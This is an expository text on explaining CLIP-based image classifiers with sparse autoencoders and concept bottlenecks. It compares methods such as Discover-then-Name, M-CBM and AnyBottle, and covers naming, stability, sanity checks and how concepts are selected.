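ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum, in which each unit has its own direction p:

â = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + …

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise the average over many images of

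‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

SpLiCE minimises almost the same expression for each image, but an autoencoder also learns the directions. After training, the autoencoder computes each image's weights with one matrix multiplication instead of fitting them again.

A single entry of an embedding usually responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than the embedding has entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few concepts occur in any one image. If an autoencoder has more units than the embedding has entries, it has room for one unit per concept, and the penalty on activations pushes it to rebuild each image's embedding from only a few units.

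The formula has no term for concepts, though, and the penalty can also merge two of them into one unit. Suppose that "fur" has the direction (1, 0), "snow" has (0, 1), and all decoder directions have length 1. An image of a furry dog in snow is then (1, 1). Two separate units reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single unit with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41, so its penalty is lower. If fur and snow nearly always occur together in the training images, the autoencoder may learn one unit for both, and an analyst could not tell from that unit which of the two a husky classifier depends on.

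A TopK autoencoder limits the number of active units without the penalty, by keeping only the K largest activations for each image. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) point out that the penalty shrinks all activations, while TopK uses the same K for every image, however simple or crowded. They propose a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to rebuild embeddings at several levels of detail at once.

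### Discover-then-Name

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used an autoencoder to build a concept bottleneck from CLIP. They trained the autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, without using the captions. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 entries, the autoencoder had 8,192 units.

They then embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each unit the word with the highest cosine similarity to its decoder direction. (The printed formula has "argmin", which would pick the least similar word, but the text makes clear that the most similar was intended.) The reasoning is that the decoder direction is what the autoencoder outputs when only that unit is active, so it should resemble the embedding of a word for the concept the unit represents.

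The last step trains a linear classifier on the activations, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights small. A new task requires repeating only this step. The table gives accuracy in percent with the ResNet-50 encoder.

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
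| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.6 | 38.7 | 75.6 | 41.6 |

The method nearly matches the probe on ImageNet and does well on the other three tasks, using the same set of units for all four. These results are not evidence that the names are correct, because, as in other linear bottlenecks, the final layer can reproduce the probe whatever the concepts are called, as long as the units reconstruct the embedding well.

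The units could also explain zero-shot CLIP without a new classifier. The class score splits into contributions as in the husky example, with each unit's activation and direction replacing a word's weight and direction. Rao and colleagues used the zero-shot accuracy of rebuilt embeddings to choose among autoencoders, but the explanations they present are of the newly trained classifiers.

Those explanations look mostly sensible. For two junkyard pictures, "corrosion" contributed most, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, which matched the contents of each picture. For a glacier, the top concepts included "alps" and "everest".

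### Do the images fit the names?

Rao and colleagues sorted the 8,192 units by the similarity between each unit's direction and its name, then drew five from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000 for a survey with 22 respondents. For comparison, they added nine single entries of the CLIP embedding, named with an existing method. Respondents saw twelve strongly activating images and the assigned word for each unit, and rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it.

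The autoencoder's units scored clearly higher than the embedding's own entries on both questions. Units less similar to their names were less consistent, and the bottom group did poorly. That group is about a quarter of all units, so a sizeable part of the dictionary probably has no concept that people can recognise. The survey covered only 15 of the 8,192 units, and showing the word alongside the images may have helped respondents see a common theme.

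A second test used SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs that people labelled with 102 attributes, and took those attributes as the word list. Rao and colleagues merged units with the same name, discarded those that matched their name badly, and chose an activation threshold for each attribute on separate images. They scored the result with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly predicted attributes by the number that are predicted, true or both. The autoencoder scored 18.3%, lower than the 22.0% from simply thresholding CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name.

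Neither method was trained on these attributes, so the comparison is reasonably fair. CLIP's text similarity is the better starting point for someone who already has a concept in mind, because a discovered unit with the right name may be a worse detector. The autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Naming brings the word list back

Finding concepts requires no vocabulary, but naming them does, and the naming step always assigns a word, even when none fits. Rao and colleagues found two units both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each unit got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a well-known bridge of the corresponding type. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation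 would conclude that the classifier had recognised the city.

Two units named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" when the word list included longer phrases, and "ornaments" and "branches" when "tree" was removed. The units themselves did not change, so an explanation should state which word list it used. It can also show the second- and third-best words with no extra work. If the top three words are "bridge", "viaduct" and "river", the name is probably about right, but three unrelated words suggest that the list has no good name for the unit.

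Some errors are harder to classify. In one example, the unit "plane" was active for a picture of an airport terminal. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a correlation CLIP has learned between planes and airports. It could also be a naming error, if the unit responds to airports in general and "plane" was just the closest word. Testing the unit on pictures of planes in the open sky and of terminals without planes would help distinguish these explanations.

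### Measuring the quality of a label

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can describe a unit in its own words instead of choosing from a list. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) measured how good such descriptions are. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a unit and images that don't, and asked it what the first group had in common that the second lacked.

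They scored each label by giving GPT-4.1 the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the unit, and asking whether each image showed the concept. The semantic label quality (SLQ) metrics are the precision, recall and F1 of these answers, using whether the unit activated as the ground truth. Guessing gives an F1 of 50%.

More examples helped on all three collections. Going from one example to 24 raised F1 from 48.2% to 60.9% on computer-generated faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% on tissue slides and from 63.4% to 69.7% on satellite images. Other choices depended on the images:

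- Strongly activating images worked best for the faces. For the tissue and satellite images, it was better to draw from everything above the 40th or 50th percentile of activation, because the extremes are often outliers. A unit for weak tissue staining, for instance, may be most active on an empty slide.
- Randomly chosen counterexamples beat similar-looking ones on every collection. Artificial image pairs, generated to differ only in the concept, raised F1 from 65.9% to 67.2% on the faces but lowered it on the other two.

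Most of these tests used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Models trained with text gave similar results on the faces, where CLIP scored 67.3% and SigLIP 69.2%. These scores are averages, and individual units differ widely. Of 512 units for the faces, 281 did not reach an F1 of 75% with either random or generated counterexamples.

A high score also doesn't prove that a label is right. Meissen and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Suppose a unit detects its true concept with an F1 of φ, and the proposed label coincides with that concept to a degree c, meaning that a share c of the images with either one also have the other. If the errors are independent, the measured F1 is about

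c × φ

If c is 0.8, a unit that detects snow perfectly but is labeled "husky" scores 0.8, the same as a unit that really detects huskies with an F1 of 0.8. The paper's results contain milder cases. For directions trained on known attributes, the label generated for "red lipstick" was "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the label for "dark hair" was "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Yet the generated labels averaged 85.2%, close to the 88.2% of the correct ones. Deciding which label is right requires images that show one candidate concept without the other, such as huskies indoors and snowfields without dogs.

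### Treating the name as a hypothesis

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) deals with doubtful names by retraining the concepts to match them. Its method, M-CBM, trains an autoencoder on the features of an existing classifier. GPT-4.1 names each unit of the autoencoder from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and is instructed not to use class names. For each named concept, GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images as containing it or not. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the classifier's features, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from that layer's output.

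The table gives accuracy in percent when an average of five concepts accounts for 95% of the total contributions to a class score. (Engineers Ireland, in a news report on the method, describes five as a limit for each prediction, but in the paper it is an average.)

| Images | Original classifier | M-CBM | Label-free bottleneck | Discover-then-Name, ResNet-50 | Discover-then-Name, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
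| Birds (CUB) | 76.7 | 73.7 | 58.1 | 38.2 | 48.1 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 72.8 | 61.4 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 46.7 | 60.2 |

Discover-then-Name's accuracy here is far below its 72.9% on ImageNet, so that higher figure depends on adding up many small contributions. Rao and colleagues had reported that using very few concepts per decision reduces accuracy only slightly, but they counted the concepts needed to reach 90% of a class score, which is a looser standard. The comparison with M-CBM is also uneven, because M-CBM started from ordinary classifiers already trained on the task, while Discover-then-Name used CLIP and an autoencoder trained on general web images. De Santis and colleagues did not test their method on CLIP, although nothing in the procedure prevents it.

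Retraining makes the names more trustworthy, because each concept now has to match GPT-4.1's judgement of which images show it. When the concept layer was tested on whether it could detect these concepts in new images, its average ROC-AUC was 90% for the birds and 89% for ImageNet (50% is chance). But the retrained concept is no longer the unit that the autoencoder found. If GPT-4.1 misnames a snow unit as "husky", the new layer will learn to detect huskies, and snow will disappear from the explanation. Leakage also remains a problem, since a version with random words as concepts still did far better than chance.

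Cost is another consideration. Naming and marking took about $0.16 per concept, which comes to roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

### Different runs find different concepts

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so training it again can produce a different set of concepts. Fel and colleagues measured this by training the same autoencoder several times on the same data, pairing the units of two runs as closely as possible, and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical sets of concepts would score 1. A TopK autoencoder with 2,000 units on DINOv2 scored 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in the other run; its closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

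Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that about half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. The average alone can't establish this, because every unit could instead have changed by a similar amount. In either case, an explanation that relies on a single unit may not be repeatable.

They address this by tying the directions to the data. They group the embeddings into 32,000 clusters and require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with positive weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows small departures from these averages. Its stability was 0.93, and it explained 89.3% of the variance in the features, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary TopK autoencoder.

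Part of this gain may come from the published code starting each direction at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the clusters also start from the same dictionary. Stability doesn't guarantee that the concepts are right, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

A test with known answers is therefore more informative. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some unit was active exactly when a given object was present. With SigLIP, a TopK autoencoder was right 82.9% of the time and RA-SAE 95.9%. For a set of 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the first figure is weaker than it looks. The improvement is large, but the autoencoder had exactly as many units as there were objects, a number nobody knows for real photographs.

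The practical way to check an explanation of CLIP is to train the autoencoder at least twice more and look for the important units in the new runs. If a "snow" unit drives a husky prediction in one run, the other runs should contain a similar direction with a similar contribution.

### Comparison with random directions

Some of the evidence for autoencoders would look nearly as good if they had learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial embeddings made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them, including a Matryoshka version, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among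 the most frequent, so a rare cue, such as a photographer's watermark, is easy to miss, as it was with CSM's variance filter.

They then trained autoencoders on language models, keeping parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This version scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe its units, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. For editing facts in the model's output, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

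The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. A version with completely fixed decoder directions is a stricter comparison. It explained only 57% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored 0.55 on the editing test. But it did nearly as well as full training when a single unit had to predict a labelled concept, scoring 0.69 against 0.72. With tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance.

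The evidence for CLIP is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on four inner layers by looking at the images that activated some of the rarer units. Trained units showed clearer concepts in two layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two. The researchers reported no scores and did not examine the final embedding that CLIP uses for classification. Anyone who reports a quality score for discovered concepts can provide the missing comparison with little extra work by training a second autoencoder with fixed random directions and reporting its score too.

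### Latent activation coherence

Checking thousands of units by eye is impractical, so researchers have looked for automatic measures of whether a unit stands for one thing. In 2025, Pach and colleagues proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which uses a separate encoder to embed the images that activate a unit, then averages the similarities between them. Filus and Pokuciński object in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) that the result depends on the encoder. Random pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so CLIP makes almost any group of images look coherent.

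Their own measure uses only the autoencoder. It takes pairs of images that activate a unit and compares the full sets of active units, A and B:

score = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one image activates "fur", "snow" and "sled" and another activates "fur", "snow" and "tree", the images share two of four units, so the pair scores 0.5. The unit's score is the average over many pairs.

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether the score predicts anything useful by training classifiers on the units of 18 CLIP autoencoders and deleting the units with the largest weights for a class. Autoencoders with higher average coherence lost more accuracy on that class. The correlation was 0.86 when they deleted four units, compared with 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score, but it was no longer significant when they deleted 16 or more.

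The coherence score has two biases that matter when choosing an autoencoder. It is higher for units whose images are also alike in other ways. A unit for "yellow" that responds to taxis, bananas and canaries would score low even though it stands for one concept, while a unit that merges huskies with snow would score high. The score is also higher when fewer units are active per image. Two images that share only the unit in question score 1/19 (0.05) if each has ten active units, and 1/127 (0.008) if each has 64. Coherence is therefore best for comparing units within one autoencoder, or autoencoders with the same number of active units.

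### Choosing the size and the sparsity

Published dictionaries vary widely in size. Meissen and colleagues used half as many units as the embedding has entries, while Rao and colleagues used eight times as many. De Santis and colleagues used at most four times as many to limit the annotation work. For CLIP, the number of active units per image seems to matter more than dictionary size. The table shows Filus and Pokuciński's results for TopK autoencoders on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a probe of the original CLIP features reached 89.8%.

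| Active units per image | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, 2× units | Probe accuracy, 4× units | Probe accuracy, 8× units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70–71% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| 32 | 85–86% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| 64 | 89–90% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.8% |

Increasing the number of active units from 10 to 32 adds 12 to 17 points, but going from 32 to 64 adds only about 2, so about 32 is a reasonable starting point for similar data. Quadrupling the dictionary size adds at most 4 points and sometimes lowers the score slightly.

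Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing dictionary size and sparsity, because it is nearly always higher with more active units. Rao and colleagues chose their settings by zero-shot accuracy, which for ResNet-50 led to the largest dictionary and the weakest sparsity penalty they tried. A better rule for an explanation is to set the lowest acceptable agreement between predictions from the rebuilt and original embeddings, then take the sparsest autoencoder that meets it. The dictionary size can depend on how much detail the task needs. The dictionary is too small if one unit covers both arch bridges and suspension bridges when the classifier has to tell them apart, and too large if "bridge" is split into a dozen units whose differences don't matter.

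### Dead, duplicated and unnameable units

A dead unit is never active on the training images. Dead units don't harm an explanation, but having many of them makes the dictionary effectively smaller than intended. Rao and colleagues restarted them every ten passes through the data. Filus and Pokuciński added a loss term that revives them, which left at most 0.4% dead for CLIP but up to 12% for BLIP2, another image-text model.

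De Santis and colleagues delete units that are active on only a handful of images, as long as the original classifier's average performance on rebuilt features hardly changes. This saves money on naming, but deleting a unit for a watermark that appears on one image in a thousand would also hardly change the average. An analyst looking for spurious cues should inspect the rare units before deleting them.

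Units with the same name may be duplicates, with similar directions and the same activating images, or they may represent different things that share a word, like the two bridges. De Santis and colleagues merge units when the embeddings of their names have a cosine similarity above 0.98. This test compares the names but not the directions. Duplicates distort a ranking because they split a concept's contribution between units. If two "snow" units contribute 0.06 each and "fur" contributes 0.10, fur ranks first even though snow contributes 0.12 in total.

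An unnameable unit has low similarity even to its closest word, and its top images have nothing obvious in common. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, one such unit was named "specified", and another, named "clic", was among the five concepts in their classifier for land birds. A longer word list or a multimodal language model may find a better name. If neither does, and the unit contributes a lot to the prediction, it is more accurate to list it by number with its top images, since leaving it out would make the remaining concepts look more important than they are.

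## Choosing the fewest concepts that reproduce a classifier's outputs

A sparse autoencoder for CLIP can have 8,192 units, far more than anyone will read, and limiting the number of concepts per class doesn't solve the problem. The label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues uses 25 to 35 concepts for each class, but they differ between classes. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) found that an average of 4,238 concepts affected at least one class score for an ImageNet picture. Comparing only "husky" with "wolf" would involve at most 70 of these, but checking the whole model would require reading nearly all of them.

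A short list of concepts is useful only if it includes the ones the classifier depends on. One way to look for them is to add concepts one at a time until a weighted sum of them reproduces the classifier's outputs. This can work with a few dozen concepts, although a different few dozen may work equally well.

### Greedy selection with a residual

Testing every possible set of 30 concepts from a pool of thousands would take far too long. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a shortcut that adds one concept at a time. It first picks the concept most closely related to the target, fits its weight, and calculates the residual, the part of the target that the fit misses. It then picks the concept most closely related to the residual, refits all the weights together, recalculates the residual, and repeats. A concept's score in each round is the absolute value of the dot product between its activation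 vector and the residual, divided by the Euclidean norm of its activation vector.

In an invented example, a classifier's output for "husky" is twice the activation for snow plus the activation for pointed ears. The pool of concepts also contains "sled dog", which responds to both snow and pointed ears.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
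| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.54 | 0.35 |
| Pointed ears | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| Sled dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Husky output | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Residual after round 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | | |

"Sled dog" has the highest score, so the algorithm selects it first and gives it a weight of 1.5. In round 2, "snow" and "pointed ears" tie. If the algorithm adds "snow", refitting gives "sled dog" and "snow" a weight of 1 each, which reproduces all four outputs exactly. If it adds "pointed ears", refitting gives "sled dog" a weight of 2 and "pointed ears" a weight of −1, which also reproduces them exactly.

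The classifier's own formula, 2 × snow + 1 × pointed ears, is also exact. Three different pairs of concepts therefore match the classifier perfectly, and pointed ears count in favour of "husky" in one pair and against it in another. Choosing between the pairs requires images in which the "sled dog" activation differs from the sum of the other two, such as a floppy-eared sled dog on grass.

### How AnyBottle selects concepts

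*AnyBottle* (2026), by Wolfgang Stammer and four colleagues, applies this idea to the units of a sparse autoencoder. The classifier to be matched, called the teacher, is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on labelled images to predict an image's class from its embedding by a frozen image encoder. The autoencoder works on the same encoder's embeddings of small image patches, and a concept's activation for an image is its highest value on any patch.

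Let Y hold the teacher's outputs, with a row for each image and a column for each class. Let C hold the activations of the concepts selected so far, plus a column of ones. A least-squares fit finds the weights W that minimise ‖Y − CW‖², and the residual is

R = Y − CW

The column of ones accounts for the average output, so a concept that is equally active in every image gains nothing by matching that average. Each round then has five steps:

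1. Take the 200 images with the largest residuals.
2. In each image, find up to ten patches that affect the teacher's output but not the current bottleneck's. Stammer and colleagues call these blind spots.
3. List the five or ten concepts most active in each image's blind spots, and drop any that turn up in fewer than three images.
4. Shortlist the 30 concepts that are strongest and most widespread.
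5. Add the shortlisted concept with the highest score, ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, where c is its list of activations, and retrain the bottleneck's linear classifier.

With a single class, the score is the same as in the husky example. The restriction to blind spots is meant to exclude concepts that merely tend to occur in the same images as the missing evidence. If the teacher relies on a husky's face, a unit that responds to the sled behind the dog should not be shortlisted. One weakness is that when the teacher misclassifies an image, the method still computes the teacher's map for the true class, so the map shows evidence for a class the teacher did not predict.

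Selection stops when the bottleneck's accuracy on a validation set is within 0.1 points of the teacher's. It also stops when no useful candidates remain, when progress stalls for 10 or 20 rounds, or when it reaches a limit of 300 or 500 rounds. The method returns the concept set with the best validation accuracy.

A final training stage, called nested dropout, lets the classifier work when the list is cut short at any point. Each training step picks a random cut-off, sets every later concept to zero, and trains the classifier to predict the true label from the rest. When the finished model classifies an image, it can add concepts in order of selection and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, while a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%. Stopping early gives a shorter explanation, but a later concept could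 have changed the prediction.

### What the short lists achieve

The table compares AnyBottle with a version that adds concepts at random. The gap is the bottleneck's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with every class weighted equally. Consistency measures how similar in meaning a concept's most strongly activating patches are, and higher is better.

| Images (classes) | Concepts | Gap | Consistency | Concepts, random | Gap, random | Consistency, random |
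|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (10) | 34 | +0.3 | 0.44 | 185 | +0.2 | 0.27 |
| Dog breeds (10) | 37 | −1.8 | 0.34 | 129 | −1.4 | 0.28 |
| Machines (15) | 110 | +0.3 | 0.40 | 265 | +0.4 | 0.31 |
| Animals and machines (20) | 76 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 150 | −0.9 | 0.34 |
| Flowers (102) | 166 | +1.1 | 0.27 | 231 | +1.0 | 0.24 |
| Skin lesions (7) | 447 | −2.2 | 0.29 | 428 | −11.7 | 0.21 |

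Stammer and colleagues report an average gap of −0.4 for the full method and −2.1 for random selection, but nearly all of that difference comes from the skin lesions. On the other five collections, the averages are −0.08 and −0.14. Since both versions keep adding concepts until they perform about as well as the teacher, a small gap is not evidence that the concepts were well chosen. On those five collections, careful selection helps by making the lists less than half as long on average and their concepts more consistent.

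The full method kept an average of 145 concepts across all six collections. In other ablations, this average rose to 166 without the prefiltering of candidates, to 191 without the restriction to blind spots as well, and to 231 with random selection. Before selection, the researchers also fine-tune the autoencoder so that the embeddings it rebuilds give the same teacher outputs as the originals. Without this step, the list for everyday objects grew from 34 to 81 concepts and the gap on skin lesions widened to −12.4 points, although the lists for the dog breeds and the animals and machines did not get longer. In all collections except the everyday objects and the dog breeds, selection began with one concept per class chosen by a separate rule, so up to 102 of the 166 flower concepts did not come from the residual.

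AnyBottle generally used fewer concepts than four earlier bottlenecks, and its concepts were more consistent in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, the methods used different encoders. AnyBottle used CLIP-DINOiser, a CLIP model modified to pool information from patches differently. The label-free bottleneck, Discover-then-Name and Res-CBM used ordinary CLIP models, while Schrodi and colleagues' bottleneck used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. AnyBottle's text experiments used Gemma, a language model that is not CLIP-style.

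Even with a CLIP encoder, the lists describe a teacher trained on labels, not zero-shot CLIP. Explaining zero-shot predictions would mean using zero-shot CLIP's class scores as Y, and the selection step would work the same way.

### Matching the embedding or the class vectors

Gong and colleagues' PCBM-ReD selects concepts that rebuild the image embeddings rather than the classifier's outputs. It trains an autoencoder on the task's images and has a multimodal language model describe the 20 images that most activate each unit. A second language model turns the descriptions into ten candidate phrases and scores each from 1 to 10. Only phrases scoring above 6 go on to the greedy selection, which judges each candidate by the error that remains after refitting all the weights. This is more exact than AnyBottle's score, which underrates a candidate that overlaps with concepts already on the list.

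With labels, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe. Without labels, it averaged 69.73%, almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's 69.69%. However, the search for the number of concepts per image starts at 650 and goes up. Because the embedding has 768 entries, 650 independent phrases can closely rebuild almost any embedding regardless of their meaning, so the match with zero-shot CLIP is less impressive than it looks. An explanation that shows only the top three of 650 or more terms also omits most of the sum.

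Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, match the classifier's weights. Their method, OpenCBM, trains a ResNet-18 on the task while pulling its features towards CLIP's image embeddings, so that CLIP's text directions become meaningful in the network's feature space. It then rebuilds each class vector v as a weighted sum of text directions:

v ≈ α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + …

If the user's phrases leave a large residual, OpenCBM searches a bigger list for the phrase closest in direction to the residual, subtracts the best multiple of that phrase, and repeats. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, this search does not refit the earlier weights. In the husky example, it would keep the weight on "sled dog" at 1.5, give "snow" a weight of 0.25, and still have an error, although different weights on those two concepts would match the outputs exactly.

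Matching weights is also a stricter requirement than matching outputs. If the image embeddings don't vary along some direction, an error in the class vector along that direction shifts every image's score by the same amount. A method that fits outputs can correct this shift with a constant, but OpenCBM, which matches weights, may use phrases to reduce the error.

The network reached 83.3% on the CUB birds, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Tan and colleagues then rebuilt its class vectors from random samples of LaBo's 10,000 bird phrases. Accuracy was 44.1% with 500 phrases, 80.3% with 1,000 and 82.9% with 2,000. They conclude that the list is redundant, but a simpler explanation is that the class vectors have 1,024 entries, so about 1,000 varied phrases can nearly rebuild any such vector. The recovered accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the phrases describe what the network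 uses.

The search for missing phrases had a similar problem. For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, the first phrases it added included "tree" and "melodious song". The photograph may well include a tree, but "melodious song" can't describe anything visible. That phrase closes the numerical gap because its text direction happens to lie near the residual.

### Selecting for accuracy on the labels

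Three other methods are not trained to match a teacher. Schrodi and colleagues discover concepts by factorising a network's features into non-negative parts, then train a new classifier on the true labels. Between the two steps, a selector keeps only the concepts most similar to each image and sets the rest to zero. The table shows results from an earlier version of their paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), with accuracy in percent.

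| Images | Concepts available | Used per image | Accuracy | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 81 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 51 | 50.9 | 53.7 |

Without the selector and its accompanying dropout, accuracy on ImageNet was 79.6% with nearly all 3,000 concepts active, so cutting the number to 21 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The 2025 version keeps a fixed number of the largest similarities and uses 42 concepts per ImageNet image. These counts are per image, so someone reviewing the whole model still has 3,000 concepts to inspect, while AnyBottle's 34 are the entire list for its task. The main experiments used ResNets, not CLIP-style encoders.

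The training also changes how the decision is made. Schrodi and colleagues noticed that their classifier tended to rely too much on a single concept, so they randomly switched concepts off during training to spread the decision over more of them. This may improve the classifier, but if the original network depends on one concept, that dependence will not be visible in the new classifier.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024) uses CLIP and learns an on-off switch for every concept in every image. When Schrodi and colleagues tried this type of switch in their own model, an average of 1,996 of the 3,000 concepts stayed on for ImageNet. The switches are also a new source of leakage, because a separate layer sets them directly from the image embedding. The pattern of which concepts are on can therefore carry class information that the concepts' names don't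 convey.

Res-CBM, the method of *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds learned vectors to a list of named concepts and then replaces them one at a time. Each replacement starts near the average of the named concepts. Training then pulls it towards whatever improves the predictions and also towards the nearest words in a large vocabulary, through the penalty

1 − (average cosine similarity to the M nearest words)

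A vector can keep this penalty low by lying between several words without matching any of them, so its final name may be only approximate. Accuracy before the naming step is not informative either, because the model can have enough vectors to copy a linear probe completely. According to Stammer and colleagues, Res-CBM learns twice as many vectors as there are classes, up to 64, so any task with 64 classes or fewer gets at least one vector per class, which is enough. In tests by Gong and colleagues, the finished model averaged 83.39% on the 11 datasets, about 4 points below the probe, so the naming step or the training probably loses some of the accuracy that the free vectors could provide.

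### What matching a teacher proves

A short list of concepts that reproduces a teacher's outputs on new images is useful for predicting those outputs, and a random list of the same length often fails to do this. But the teacher doesn't necessarily use the listed concepts. In the husky example, "sled dog" and snow together predict every output of a classifier that has no "sled dog" term.

Such substitutions are likely because real pools contain many correlated concepts. Tan and colleagues point out that unlimited combinations of vectors can rebuild the same residual. They see the task of interpretable machine learning as finding an understandable model within a Rashomon set, a collection of equally accurate models. This aim is reasonable for building a new classifier but poor for an audit, because the most understandable model in the set may leave out the watermark that the original classifier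 responds to.

AnyBottle's results show a sign of this problem. Three runs on the machine images had almost identical accuracy, but the number of concepts they selected varied with a standard deviation of 14, so they can't all have chosen the same set.

Using the true labels can also make the bottleneck's outputs differ from its teacher's. AnyBottle uses labels to compute the teacher's maps, to choose the best set and to train the final classifier. The clearest example is a text experiment in which the teacher, a language model, classified sentences from medical abstracts by their role. The teacher's accuracy was about 28%, while the bottleneck's was 44%. A faithful copy would have stayed near 28%, so many of the bottleneck's decisions differed from the teacher's. The same could happen with zero-shot CLIP wherever its accuracy is low, since it also works from class names without training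 on the task. Training the final classifier on the teacher's outputs instead of the labels would prevent most of this divergence.

Stammer and colleagues note that a bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut its teacher uses. This is an advantage for an explanation, provided the shortcuts are still in the concept pool. PCBM-ReD's scoring step tends to remove them.

### How many concepts to keep

The best guide to how many concepts to keep is a plot of agreement with the original classifier against the number of concepts, measured on images not used to select them. A second curve, for concepts drawn at random from the same pool, shows how much agreement an arbitrary list of the same length would achieve. The list can end where the curve for the selected concepts levels off, as long as it is still well above the random curve. When the number of concepts approaches the number of dimensions in the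 embedding, random concepts reproduce the classifier about as well as selected ones, so the names of the selected concepts explain little about it.

AnyBottle's results suggest that 30 to 80 concepts is a sensible first range for tasks with 10 to 20 familiar classes. AnyBottle kept three to four concepts per class for the everyday objects, the dog breeds, and the collection of both animals and machines, seven for the collection of machines alone, and fewer than two for the flowers. The skin lesions needed 64 per class, which Stammer and colleagues attribute partly to a weak teacher. On three of the six collections, the first 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the bottleneck's full accuracy.

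Loosening the stopping rule slightly can remove many concepts and lower test accuracy by more than the added tolerance. When the allowed gap to the teacher's validation accuracy rose from 0 to 0.2 points, the list for everyday objects shrank from 34 to 25 concepts and the one for machines from 143 to 89. Accuracy on the test images fell by 0.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. With a tolerance of this size, the list can also leave out a rare cue such as a watermark, so anyone looking for one should add it by hand and measure its effect separately.

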